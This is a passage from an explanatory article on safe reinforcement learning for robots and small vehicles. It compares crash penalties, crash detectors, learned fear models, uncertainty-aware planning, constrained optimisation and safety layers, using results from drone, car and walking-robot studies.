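at its current speed v, where a is its maximum deceleration and 0.1 seconds is its reaction time. In v/(2a) seconds at constant speed, the robot covers v²/(2a), exactly the distance it needs to stop. The rule therefore leaves no margin beyond the reaction time, and a small error in a distance reading can make the brake too late.

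The policy loses 35 points of reward whenever maximum braking follows in the next step. It also loses reward for driving slowly, departing from the person's commands and coming near obstacles. The penalty for coming near an obstacle is 4 per step if the planned path passes half a metre from it, so one emergency stop is penalised about as much as nine such steps.

The researchers then had an expert drive for an hour with each version of the system:

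| System | Collisions | Emergency stops | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14 | – | 0.47 m/s |
| Emergency brake only | 4 | 27 | 0.31 m/s |
| Brake and conventional planner | 2 | 7 | 0.44 m/s |
| Brake and learned policy | 3 | 8 | 0.53 m/s |
| SAFER (brake, learned policy and a short search) | 1 | 3 | 0.51 m/s |

With the brake alone, emergency stops were almost seven times as common as collisions, so they give the learner many more examples with far less damage. The robot can stop unnecessarily, and Srouji and colleagues accept these false positives as a conservative signal. The four collisions show that the brake also missed some dangers or reacted too late. The reward has no separate penalty for a collision, so hitting something the sensors didn't register, such as a pane of glass, could go unpenalized. To reduce this risk, the group added ultrasonic sensors, which can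 detect glass.

The full system did best, but the difference between one collision and two in an hour could be chance. In 60 further trials at a narrow doorway and with a person walking toward the robot, it had one collision, compared with five for the conventional planner and 11 for the learned policy without the search. The search seems to have prevented many of the learned policy's collisions. Nobody trained a version with a penalty for actual collisions, so the experiment can't show which signal a robot learns more from.

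### How to check a detector before using it for reward

A designer can test a crash detector before learning starts by letting it record alarms without changing the reward. The numbers below are for the example car with C = 100.

1. **Define a crash.** Decide whether a scrape, a gentle bump or a wheel on the kerb counts, and write the definition down before looking at any data.
2. **Make an independent record.** Film the car from outside with a synchronised camera and have a person mark each contact. Have a second person mark a sample, to see how far they agree.
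3. **Stage crashes.** Push or drive the car into walls, glass and soft objects at several speeds and angles, including slow scrapes. Count the misses separately for each kind of contact. Even if the detector catches 30 out of 30, the true miss rate could still be about 10 per cent.
4. **Drive hard without touching anything.** Include the fastest bends, full braking, rough ground and a nearly empty battery. To keep the cost of false alarms below 1 per cent of the full-speed reward, the car can have at most one every 10,000 steps, or about every 17 minutes. Confirming this with reasonable confidence takes about 50 minutes of driving without a false alarm.
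5. **Measure the delay.** Compare the time of each alarm with the contact on video, and move the penalty back to the right step before training.
6. **Compare whole runs.** Calculate the reward for a fast clean lap, a slow clean lap and a lap with scrapes, once with the detector's alarms and once with the contacts that people marked. If the two versions rank the laps differently, fix the detector before adjusting C.
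7. **Repeat the check during training.** The policy will change how the car drives and may find contacts that the detector misses. Review a random sample of video without alarms after each large change in behaviour, and stop training if alarms become rarer while contacts on video do not.

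## How have robots learned from real crashes, and at what cost?

Even a perfect crash detector triggers a penalty only when the robot crashes. The learner therefore needs real or predicted crashes to learn from, and these become rarer as the robot improves.

### How the signal fades

Suppose the example car's replay buffer holds its last 100,000 steps, or 2.8 hours of driving, and the learner draws 256 of them at random for each update.

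| Average time between crashes | Crashes in the buffer | Updates that include a crash | Chance that the buffer has no crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 92% | Practically 0 |
| 100 seconds | 100 | 23% | Practically 0 |
| 17 minutes | 10 | 2.5% | 0.005% |
| 2.8 hours | 1 | 0.26% | 37% |
| 28 hours | 0.1 | 0.03% | 90% |

Raising the crash penalty C doesn't give the robot more crashes to learn from. If it crashes once every 2.8 hours, raising C from 10 to 1,000 means that about one update in 390 makes a huge correction and the others make none.

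This would do little harm if the learner kept its estimates in a table, because the −10 at 30 centimetres from the wall would stay there until the car came back. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so each update for safe driving also shifts the estimates near walls. If the car keeps earning reward one metre from a wall, the estimates for 60 and 30 centimetres can rise as well, until they favour driving at the wall again. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

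Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, argue that large negative rewards don't stop an agent from repeating crashes, because the network stops assigning low values to the actions that cause them once the crashes have left the replay buffer. They give the example of a self-driving car that would have to hit a few pedestrians periodically to keep avoiding them.

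They built a simple game to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right each turn, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward is the player's position, so it increases toward the top of the hill, but going past either end means falling off, which ends the episode. A good player turns back shortly before the top. A standard Q-learning network quickly learned to do this, but with further training it began always moving right and fell off.

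### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is to store the states before each crash in a separate buffer that the program never empties. After a crash, the last k states go into this danger buffer, and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe one. A second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers from both and outputs a danger score, F, between 0 and 1. The learning target becomes

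y = r + γ max Q(next) − λF(next),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In effect, this is a proximity penalty that the program learns from past crashes, and it stays in force however long ago the last crash was.

F differs from the real probability of a crash because half of the fear model's training examples are dangerous. Suppose 1 per cent of all states come shortly before a crash, and a particular state leads to a crash 1 per cent of the time. That state is no more dangerous than average, but the model's correct output for it is 0.5.

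The choice of k matters because the warning has to come before failure becomes unavoidable. For the example car, k = 2 would cover only the positions at 60 and 30 centimetres, where braking no longer helps. Lipton and colleagues had this problem with Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. In unsuccessful runs, the fear model warned during exactly the last five moves, too late to save the pole, so they used k = 20 for this task instead.

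In the hill game, every learner with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 episodes. A simpler remedy, drawing crash states more often from the ordinary buffer, did no better than the standard learner. The fear model raised the score in all three Atari games tested, but in *Seaquest* the agent lost lives about as often as without it.

These experiments don't directly test the claim about large penalties. In the two simple tasks, as Lipton and colleagues describe them, the standard learner received no explicit crash penalty and lost only its later rewards when it failed. Comparing several values of C would show how much of the improvement comes from remembering crashes and how much from penalising them at all.

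The method also assumes that the best policy rarely goes near danger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, the fear penalty reduces the average reward per step by at most λε. A fast racing line might be within a few steps of a wall for a fifth of each lap. With λ = 40, as in the hill game, the bound is then 8 per step, which guarantees nothing because rewards never exceed 1.

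### Crashing a drone 11,500 times

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, deliberately crashed a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby drone with a protective hull, in 20 indoor environments. The drone took off and flew straight in a random direction until it hit something. It then returned to its starting point and flew in another direction, repeating this until a collision left it unable to recover. In 40 hours of flying, it crashed 11,500 times, or about once every 12.5 seconds.

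The drone's accelerometer marked the moment of each collision. The program labelled images from the start of each flight as safe and those just before impact as unsafe, and discarded the ones in between. A network that had already learned to recognise everyday objects then learned to classify a camera image as safe or unsafe to fly toward. This is supervised learning, without a reward or a crash penalty. The dataset keeps every crash, unlike a replay buffer that discards old ones.

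To steer, the program runs the network on the whole image and on its left and right parts. If the whole image looks safe, the drone flies forward and turns slightly toward the safer side. Otherwise it stops and turns until the way ahead looks safe. The researchers also used an early version of this policy to collect more crashes in places where the network still made mistakes.

The researchers compared the drone with three alternatives in six places, two of which it had seen in training. One alternative flew straight in the best direction, and another steered with a network that estimates distances from a single image. The third was a person who saw only the drone's camera image. The table gives the average distance in metres flown before a collision, over five flights.

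| Place | Straight line | Estimated distances | Trained on crashes | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (seen in training) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance (seen in training) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Short corridors with right-angled turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

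The crash data were clearly useful, especially near glass, where steering by distance estimates worked no better than flying straight. But the experiment doesn't show that the drone needed 11,500 crashes, because the researchers didn't train a version on fewer. Even at only about half a metre per second, the drone crashed every 22 to 115 metres in these tests.

Gandhi and colleagues call the cost of even a catastrophic failure negligible because the hulls are cheap and easy to replace, but they don't say how many they used. Automatic recovery probably saved far more than cheap parts did. If each crash had needed two minutes of a person's time, 11,500 crashes would have taken 383 hours, almost ten times as long as the flying.

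### Slowing down when a prediction is uncertain

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, tried to make the crashes gentler. Their vehicles learned to predict the probability of a collision, P, from a camera image and a planned series of commands. The planner then chose the series with the lowest total cost, which included a crash penalty of

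weight × v² × P.

This penalty is small if the vehicle is slow or the predicted probability, P, is low. But a network can underestimate the probability for a scene unlike those in its training data. Kahn and colleagues therefore trained several networks on different samples of the data and also switched off random parts of each one. When the predictions disagree, the program raises P.

Each network produces a score, which a standard function, L, converts into a probability, P. If the average score is −2 and the networks agree, P = L(−2), or about 0.12. If their scores instead have a standard deviation of 2, the program can add this to the average, giving P = L(0) = 0.5. The expected penalty is then about four times as large, and halving the speed returns it to roughly its earlier value. The vehicle therefore slows down in unfamiliar places without needing a separate rule for this.

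In simulation, the researchers also tried increasing the weight of the crash penalty without the uncertainty term, but this did not reduce training crashes. One likely reason is that a larger weight makes little difference when the network wrongly predicts a crash probability near zero. They also tried replacing the measured uncertainty in the score with a constant. Small constants didn't make training safer, and a large one did so only by making the drone much slower.

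The hardware tests were small. A one-tenth-scale car tried to drive at 1.2 metres per second past an obstacle and between walls, and switches on its front registered collisions. Each training session lasted about 15 minutes and had about 200 runs of at most five seconds. A person put the car back after every run. Over two sessions per method, the version that accounted for uncertainty had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than the version that did not. At the end, both versions completed almost 70 per cent of their runs without a collision.

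A difference of 13 per cent could easily be chance with so little data. If one version had 100 fast crashes and the other 87, for example, the gap would be smaller than the typical random variation between two such counts. The experiment shows how a car might have fewer fast crashes while learning, but it shows much less about how the car could become safe, because the final policy still crashed in about three runs out of ten.

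The researchers also trained a real drone to fly around a single obstacle, five times with each method. Training started with data from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. A pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and the program counted each takeover as a collision. The drone had substantially fewer collisions when it accounted for uncertainty, but it also flew more slowly at the end of training. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it may have been too pessimistic about its predictions, or may have kept to a cautious plan because it never looked for better ones.

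### RACER and the worst tenth of outcomes

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) combines uncertainty estimates with a gradually rising speed limit. Most learners choose the action with the highest average return, which a rare crash hardly changes. *RACER* estimates the range of possible returns and averages only the worst part, such as the worst tenth, a measure called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

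Suppose five networks each predict the return from driving on when the example car is 90 centimetres from the wall. Four predict 100, and the fifth predicts an even chance of 100 or a crash worth −10. Averaging the five predictions gives a 10 per cent probability of a crash.

| Choice | Average return | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 89 | −10 |
| Brake and turn round | 82 | 82 |

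A learner that uses the average drives on, while one that uses the worst tenth brakes. Raising C to 100 would also make braking better on average, by 82 to 80, but it would make the car more cautious everywhere, including where all five networks already estimate the risk well.

The car starts with a low speed limit, and the program raises it when even the worst-case estimates for speeds near the limit look good. It also trains the networks to give uncertain estimates for speeds above the limit, so that an untested speed doesn't look safe by accident.

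Stachowicz and Levine tested the method with a one-tenth-scale car on an outdoor figure-of-eight course. Failures were serious events such as high-speed collisions and rollovers.

| Method | Failures in training | Failures above 2 m/s | Final lap time | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner (SAC) | 4 | 2 | 5.9 s | 2.92 m/s |
| *RACER* | 2 | 0 | 5.2 s | 3.32 m/s |

Failures on hardware fell from four to two, which is exactly half, although the researchers describe the reduction as more than half. These counts are too small to support strong conclusions about crash rates on hardware. The simulated tests are stronger evidence because each method had five training runs of 250,000 steps. Here a failure was a rollover, which ended the episode without an explicit penalty.

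| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Speed, flat ground | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Speed, bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner (SAC) | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| *RACER* without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |
| *RACER* without model uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
| *RACER* | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |

Both parts of the method reduced rollovers, and the more cautious learner also ended up faster. Stachowicz and Levine suspect that rare, extreme returns disturb a network's other estimates, and that a learner with fewer crashes can therefore estimate the value of normal driving more accurately. This fits the finding in ReBound that networks poorly estimate a sudden drop in value just before a wall. Too much caution still hurt performance, which fell sharply when the car's decisions were based on only the worst 5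 per cent of outcomes or less.

### Penalising a line on the map

In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich and Zhejiang University avoided the need for impacts. They trained a one-tenth-scale car that located itself on a map. The car received the penalty when the centre of its rear axle crossed the mapped track boundary, which left some run-off space before the physical barriers, or when it pointed too far from its planned direction. A conventional controller then steered the car back, and training continued. The method follows Massiani and colleagues' advice to penalise an earlier state when one irrecoverable state leads to another.

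The conventional controller also drove during normal training. The learned policy could only adjust that controller's commands, changing steering by up to 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) and speed by between −0.5 and +2 metres per second. After about 20 minutes of training on the car's own computer, lap times were up to 11.5 per cent shorter than those of the best conventional controller, and the car exceeded 6.5 metres per second. A policy that learned without the conventional controller's commands needed about three times as much training and was slightly slower.

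The program strengthens the signal from each failure by lowering the rewards already stored in the replay buffer for the last N steps. The deductions shrink linearly with distance from the failure. With a penalty of 10 and N = 4, they are 10, 7.5, 5 and 2.5, which adds 25 to the original penalty. The penalty's effect is therefore much larger than its nominal size suggests. Some deductions may also penalize actions that had nothing to do with the failure.

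This approach depends on the car knowing where it is. Honda and colleagues did not use a map because tyre slip and collisions make position estimates unreliable, so their car had to learn about walls by hitting real ones.

### Learning from imagined crashes

A learner can also practise crashes in its own model of the vehicle. If the example car has learned that a step at full speed covers 30 centimetres, it can start from a stored moment 90 centimetres from an obstacle and predict what would have happened without braking. The program counts the third predicted position as a crash and applies the penalty, even if the real car braked in time.

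Thomas and colleagues tested this idea with the penalty from their bound. Their program collects real experience, fits several models to it, and uses them to simulate ten steps ahead from stored states. About 90 per cent of the steps in each update are simulated. As long as the stored states include some near misses, the program can keep training on simulated crashes after the real ones have stopped.

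All the experiments were in simulation, and the failures were mostly falls by walking robots. The experiments used four robots, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, with five training runs for each method. Compared with four methods that don't use a model to predict outcomes, the new method achieved similar or better returns with a fraction of the failures. An otherwise identical learner with no crash penalty learned about as fast but failed more often. These comparisons suggest that both the penalty and the model matter.

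In theory, the method uses the worst of the models' predictions, but the researchers used the average because the worst case made the robots too cautious to explore. The method didn't eliminate failures, and it needs initial real data, which came from random actions. The designer must also be able to specify which predicted states count as crashes, which is easy with exact positions in a simulator and harder with a camera. The method avoids some crashes but requires a lot of computing, and a single training run could take 72 hours on a graphics processor.

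### What did the crashes cost?

The crash totals in the hardware studies are not directly comparable because the studies counted different things. For example, Stachowicz and colleagues' *FastRLAP* counted ordinary collisions, while *RACER* counted only serious failures.

| Study | Crashes in training | Human work | Performance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, drone | 11,500 | Setting up each environment, dealing with unrecoverable crashes | 22 to 115 m per collision |
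| Kahn and colleagues, car | Fast crashes 13% lower; at most about 200 in total per session | Reset after every run | Almost 70% of runs without a collision |
| Stachowicz and colleagues, car, indoors | 82 to 135 per course | One slow lap at the start | 0 to 3 crashes per lap |
| Stachowicz and Levine, car | 2 serious failures | Resets after serious failures | 3.32 m/s |
| Honda and colleagues, car on the smaller track | At most 900 | Placing the car, changing batteries | 2.0 m/s |

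Honda and colleagues don't give a crash count for the real car, but it can have crashed at most 900 times, because each of the 900 training episodes ended after 25 seconds or after the car had recovered from a collision. The car's returns improved substantially only after about 600 episodes. In simulation, the recovery policy was in control for 10 to 22 per cent of the driving time with ReBound and 22 to 39 per cent with ordinary termination. Recovering from crashes therefore takes up a good deal of practice time even when no person has to help.

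None of the papers on the drone, Kahn and colleagues' car, *RACER* or ReBound reports repair times or the number of broken parts. This makes it hard to say whether a method with fewer crashes was also cheaper, since one fast rollover could cost more than a hundred light bumps.

The studies made crashes cheaper in several ways, and each has a drawback:

| Approach | What it saves | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
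| Driving slowly at first | Most of the impact energy, which falls to a ninth at a third of the speed | The vehicle doesn't learn how it handles at high speed |
| Soft walls, such as hoses | Damage, because the vehicle stops over a longer distance | Few places outside a laboratory have them |
| An expendable machine | Repair costs | It doesn't protect people or property |
| Earlier data, such as a slow lap | Some of the random driving at the start | The data may contain few crashes or none |
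| A learned model | Real crashes that the model can predict | Errors grow with every predicted step |
| A boundary on a map | Impacts with the real barrier | The vehicle must know its position accurately |

Earlier data may help a car get started, but even with its slow first lap, *FastRLAP* had dozens of crashes on each indoor course.

Removing the crash penalty does not prevent crashes during training. Huang and colleagues justified their zero-penalty experiment by noting that physical crashes are unacceptable in real-world training, but their simulated cars still crashed while they learned.

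### From slow impacts to fast ones

Some lessons from slow crashes should carry over to higher speeds, because a glass door or a chair in a corridor looks the same to a fast drone as to a slow one. Lessons about when to brake or how hard to steer are less likely to carry over. The table is for a small car whose tyres limit its acceleration to 5 metres per second squared in any direction.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance covered during a 0.1 s delay | Acceleration needed in a bend of 2 m radius |
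|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 10 cm | 10 cm | 0.5 m/s² |
| 3 m/s | 90 cm | 30 cm | 4.5 m/s² |
| 6 m/s | 3.6 m | 60 cm | 18 m/s² |

At 1 metre per second, the car can turn away from a wall at the last moment and never slides in the bend. If it learns at this speed that half a metre is a safe distance, it will crash at 3 metres per second. At 6 metres per second it can't follow the bend, which practice at low speed would not have shown. Training on crashes predicted by a learned model has the same weakness, because a model trained only on data in which the tyres grip will predict that they always grip. The model must also predict further ahead at higher speeds, because stopping time grows in proportion to speed.

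Honda and colleagues' recovery controller ignores slip, which does little harm at low speed. But when the same kind of controller drove the real track at high speed, it collided often and averaged a return of 8.6, compared with 73 for the learned policy.

The designer can write a crash penalty that grows with speed, so the car doesn't need to have a fast crash to learn that it is worse than a slow one. The car still has to learn how the probability of a crash changes with speed. *RACER* raises the speed limit in small steps, which keeps each new speed close to ones the car has already tried. The real car had no failures above 2 metres per second, which is encouraging, but the result comes from one small car on one course.

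Even the first fast crash may be unacceptable with a full-size vehicle. Stachowicz and Levine say their method reduces failures but doesn't provide the true safety constraint that full-scale autonomous driving would need.

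## When is a constraint or a safety layer better than a penalty?

With a constraint, a designer can specify an acceptable crash rate, such as one crash in a hundred runs, and the training program looks for a policy that keeps to it. A crash penalty only sets how much progress makes up for a crash, and the resulting crash rate depends on the track, the vehicle and the other rewards.

The usual formal version is a constrained Markov decision process. The agent receives a second signal, the cost, alongside the reward. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, the problem is to

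maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost per run ≤ limit.

If a crash also ends the run, the expected cost is the probability of a crash. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses this form but allows a separate discount factor for the cost. Discounting loosens the limit. With a factor of 0.99, a crash 100 steps away counts as only 0.37, so a policy that crashed after 100 steps in every run would still meet a limit of 0.4.

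The limit also applies to an average, so a car could meet it while crashing every time it reaches one rare kind of bend, if it drives safely everywhere else.

### How a limit becomes a penalty

The Lagrangian method turns the limit back into a crash penalty, but one that changes during training. The policy trains with a penalty of λ (lambda) per crash. After each batch of runs, the program compares the crash rate with the limit and sets

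new λ = λ + η × (crashes per run − limit),

or 0 if the result is negative. The step size, η (eta), determines how fast the penalty moves. With η = 0 the penalty never changes, so a fixed penalty is a special case, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out.

Suppose the example car has a limit of 0.05 crashes per run, a step size of 100 and an initial penalty of 0. The program updates the penalty after every 100 runs, and the car crashes 45 times in the first batch, 15 in the second and 2 in the third:

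| Batch | Penalty in use | Crashes per run | Calculation | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 + 100 × (0.45 − 0.05) | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.15 | 40 + 100 × (0.15 − 0.05) | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.02 | 50 + 100 × (0.02 − 0.05) | 47 |

The penalty falls in the last row because the car was more careful than the limit requires.

Only crashes raise the penalty, and each one adds 1 here, so the penalty needs at least 50 crashes to reach 50. Those crashes cost little in a simulator but are expensive on hardware. A larger step size would need fewer crashes, but it would make the penalty swing more when the crash count varies by chance. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that such noise keeps the penalty from settling, and that the method can oscillate or diverge unless the designer damps the updates.

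A limit on the crash rate also permits some crashes. If the rate stays below the limit, λ eventually falls to 0 and training no longer explicitly discourages the crashes that are still allowed, whereas a fixed penalty applies to every crash. A designer who wants to discourage every crash and also cap the rate can keep a penalty for the harm of each crash in the reward and add a limit.

### An example in which no penalty gives the right answer

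Massiani and colleagues proved that a finite penalty is enough when safety means never crashing. They also constructed an example in which a penalty can't replace a non-zero limit on the risk of failure. An agent starts in a safe state and can either stay there for no reward or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure must not exceed 0.01.

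Let θ (theta) be the probability that the agent takes the risky action. The reward comes one step later, so its expected value is 0.1θ, and the discounted risk is also 0.1θ. The best policy within the limit therefore has θ = 0.1. A penalty of C comes one step after the reward and counts for 0.01C, so the penalised score is

0.1θ − 0.01Cθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1C).

| θ | Discounted risk | Score, C = 9 | Score, C = 10 | Score, C = 11 |
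|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 (the best allowed) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | −0.001 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |

Below 10, the agent does best by always taking the risk, and above 10 by never taking it. At exactly 10, every policy scores 0, including the one that always fails. (This calculation covers a single choice. If an agent that stays put chooses again at every step, the best allowed θ drops to about 0.09, but every policy still scores 0 at C = 10.)

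The example proves that even the right penalty can fail to single out a policy that meets the limit. The Lagrangian method has this problem too. Its penalty can oscillate around 10 while the policy switches between the extremes, so the average over training might meet the limit even though the final policy breaks it.

Penalties don't always fail this way. Suppose a car that drives at speed v earns v per run and crashes with probability 0.01v². If the crash penalty is C, its expected score is v − 0.01Cv², which is highest at v = 50/C. Raising C from 25 to 50 lowers the best speed from 2 to 1 and the crash probability from 4 to 1 per cent. Each penalty gives one crash rate, so the designer only has to find the right penalty. In the two-state example, by contrast, reward and risk rise in exact proportion, so the agent has no reason to stop partway.

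Ramirez and colleagues give a harder case, in which the best solution under any penalty weight is one of the two extremes. They minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit. If the penalty on sin x has a weight below 1, the best x is π/2, which breaks the limit, and if the weight is above 1, the best x is 0, which is stricter than necessary. The Lagrangian method with damped updates found the correct x at every limit they tested.

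The two-state problem disappears when the limit is zero. The agent must never take the risky action, and any penalty above 10 makes avoiding it the only optimal policy. More generally, a zero limit confines the agent to the viability kernel, and finding the best policy inside it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Some risk usually remains on hardware, so designers more often work with a non-zero limit.

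### What the comparisons show

OpenAI's 2019 release note for *Safety Gym* presented the benchmark as a way to measure progress toward agents that respect safety constraints while they train. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the problem and tested several algorithms on the new tasks.

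Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a well-known algorithm, tries to keep each policy update within the limit. Massiani and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that penalty methods outperformed CPO and found policies that met the limits. Those methods were probably Lagrangian, since the benchmark's code includes Lagrangian versions of standard algorithms. If so, the result favours Lagrangian methods over CPO for enforcing a limit and is only weak evidence for fixed penalties.

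Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that their learned penalty led to fewer crashes than two constrained algorithms. They also object to the constrained approach itself, because the designer has to specify a cost as well as a reward, and the cost can be just as hard to get right. They add that the limits in use are often so high that crashes remain unacceptably frequent.

Ramirez and colleagues argue the opposite. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of this target. The Lagrangian method came that close with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid. At the target it was 84 per cent accurate, against 74 per cent for the closest fixed penalty that met the requirement. A finer search might well have found a suitable penalty,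 as the researchers acknowledge, but each attempt needs a full training run.

Their argument about accountability applies more directly to crashes. Lowering a penalty from 100 to 50 looks like routine tuning, but raising a limit from one crash per 1,000 km to two openly changes the safety standard. They recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. By that rule, a penalty would encourage a robot to pass walls at a comfortable distance, and a constraint would limit its crash rate. None of their experiments involved robots or reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that a model can satisfy a constraint in training and violate it on new data.

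Setting a limit doesn't guarantee that the learner will meet it. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated walking robots with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. The table shows total falls per training run, averaged over ten runs for each method.

| Method | HalfCheetah (moves in a plane) | Ant (four legs) | Go1 (model of a real four-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
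| PPO, no limit | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |

Both constrained methods met the limit on HalfCheetah and exceeded it on the other two robots. On Go1, CPO ended up with 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times the limit, and fell more often in training than the learner with no limit. The constrained methods still prevented most falls in two of the three tasks. Part of that reduction may come from their software, which also rescaled observations and rewards. The comparison doesn't include a tuned fixed penalty, so it can't show whether a limit did better than a well-chosen C would have.

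*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports safe and efficient learning on real robots as well as in simulation. The method keeps several possible models of how the robot moves and requires a plan to satisfy the constraint in all of them. If four models predict that the example car can stop before a wall and a fifth predicts that it will slide, the method rejects the plan, however high its predicted reward. It also limits how uncertain the models' predictions for a plan may be, so the robot explores outward from familiar situations. The guarantees are probabilistic and depend on assumptions about the robot's dynamics.

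### Replacing a dangerous action before impact

A safety layer is a program between the policy and the motors that can override the policy's command. Some layers correct a single command, and others hand control to a recovery policy for many steps. The recovery policy in ReBound starts after a crash, but a safety layer has to act early enough to prevent one. It can stop the example car when the car is 90 centimetres from the wall, but not when it is 60 centimetres away.

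Recovery RL learns when to step in. A second network, the safety critic, estimates the discounted probability of a crash:

risk(now) = 1 if the robot has crashed, otherwise γ_risk × expected risk(next).

With γ_risk = 0.9, driving on at 90 centimetres has a risk of 0.9³, or about 0.73, because the car reaches the wall three steps later. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.3, the layer blocks this command and the recovery policy brakes. The layer allows driving on at 120 centimetres because the critic estimates the risk with the layer in place, and the layer will brake one step later.

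The critic must learn about crashes before it can prevent them, so Thananjeyan and colleagues first trained it on recorded ones. For the navigation tasks, they recorded crashes by starting the robot in various places and sending it toward the nearest obstacle. On a simulated task of lifting a block without toppling others, the method used 20,000 recorded steps and still worked well with 1,000. It did much worse without this initial training.

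In simulation, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. The alternatives included a reward penalty and Lagrangian methods. The ratio is calculated after adding 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. It can favour caution, because 10 successes with no violations give 11, while 100 successes with 10 violations give about 9.

They also tested the method on a surgical research robot, which used an overhead camera to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. They compared it with a Lagrangian method and a learner that ignored the obstacles, and its ratio was about three times that of the better one. Each method had only three runs, and none of the hardware runs used a fixed penalty.

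In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The safety layer had detected the danger, but it had acted too late or the recovery policy had failed.

### Which action gets the credit?

A safety layer creates a problem for the learner. Suppose the example car is 90 centimetres from the wall and its policy commands full speed. The layer brakes instead and turns the car round, after which the future is worth 82. The program can record this in several ways:

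| What the program records | Learned value of commanding full speed | Learned value of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Only the braking that took place | No new information | 82 |
| The blocked command, with the safe outcome | 82 | 82 |
| The blocked command, with the safe outcome and a penalty of 5 | 77 | 82 |
| For comparison: the true values without the layer | −7.8 | 82 |

With the first record, the policy may keep commanding full speed toward the wall because it never learns what that command leads to. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore use the second record, and without this relabelling their robot rarely completed its task.

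The second record is accurate as long as the layer stays in place and works, because commanding full speed then ends with the car turned round. But for a car without the layer, it overstates the command's value by about 90. The learner has no reason to prefer braking, and if someone removes the layer, the car may drive into the wall.

Recoveries also cause a problem for PPO and similar algorithms, which make a command more likely if it led to a better return than expected. This update assumes that the policy chose the command, but during a recovery it didn't. A recovery often starts from a bad position and earns little, so a program that treats the braking as the policy's own choice can make the policy less likely to brake.

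Daneshmand and colleagues correct this by leaving recovery steps out of the policy update. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's choices, the recovery policy's choices and the way the robot moves. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's own terms depend on the parameters that training adjusts. The other terms disappear from the gradient, the direction in which training changes those parameters:

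gradient = average of [return × sum of ∇ log π(action | state) over the policy's own steps].

Here π is the policy's probability of choosing an action, and ∇ gives the direction that makes that action more likely. Rewards and falls during recovery still count in the return, so training still discourages commands that lead the robot into danger. The usual alternative is to reweight each step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. This fails if the recovery policy always picks the same action in a given state, because it then has no probability density to divide by.

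This result is exact for the formula, but the full training update adds approximations. *SafeExplorer* gives zero reward during recovery and discounts later value by the time recovery takes, much as ReBound does. It also teaches the policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only in recoveries that succeeded. On Ant, the full method reached the target performance in all ten runs, while versions without this rule reached it in at most two of ten, so correcting the gradient was not enough to reach it reliably.

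### Should an override carry a penalty?

*SafeExplorer* tests two simpler rules for the same safety layer. One credits the blocked command with the outcome, as Recovery RL does. The other does the same and subtracts a fixed penalty of 1 for recovery steps. Both rules are adapted to PPO, so the experiments don't test the original methods. The table again gives average falls in training.

| Rule | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
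|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the blocked command | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Credit it and subtract 1 | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| *SafeExplorer* | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The penalty made no clear difference on the first two robots and tripled the number of falls on Go1. These results are evidence against assuming that an override penalty helps, although they cover only one penalty size.

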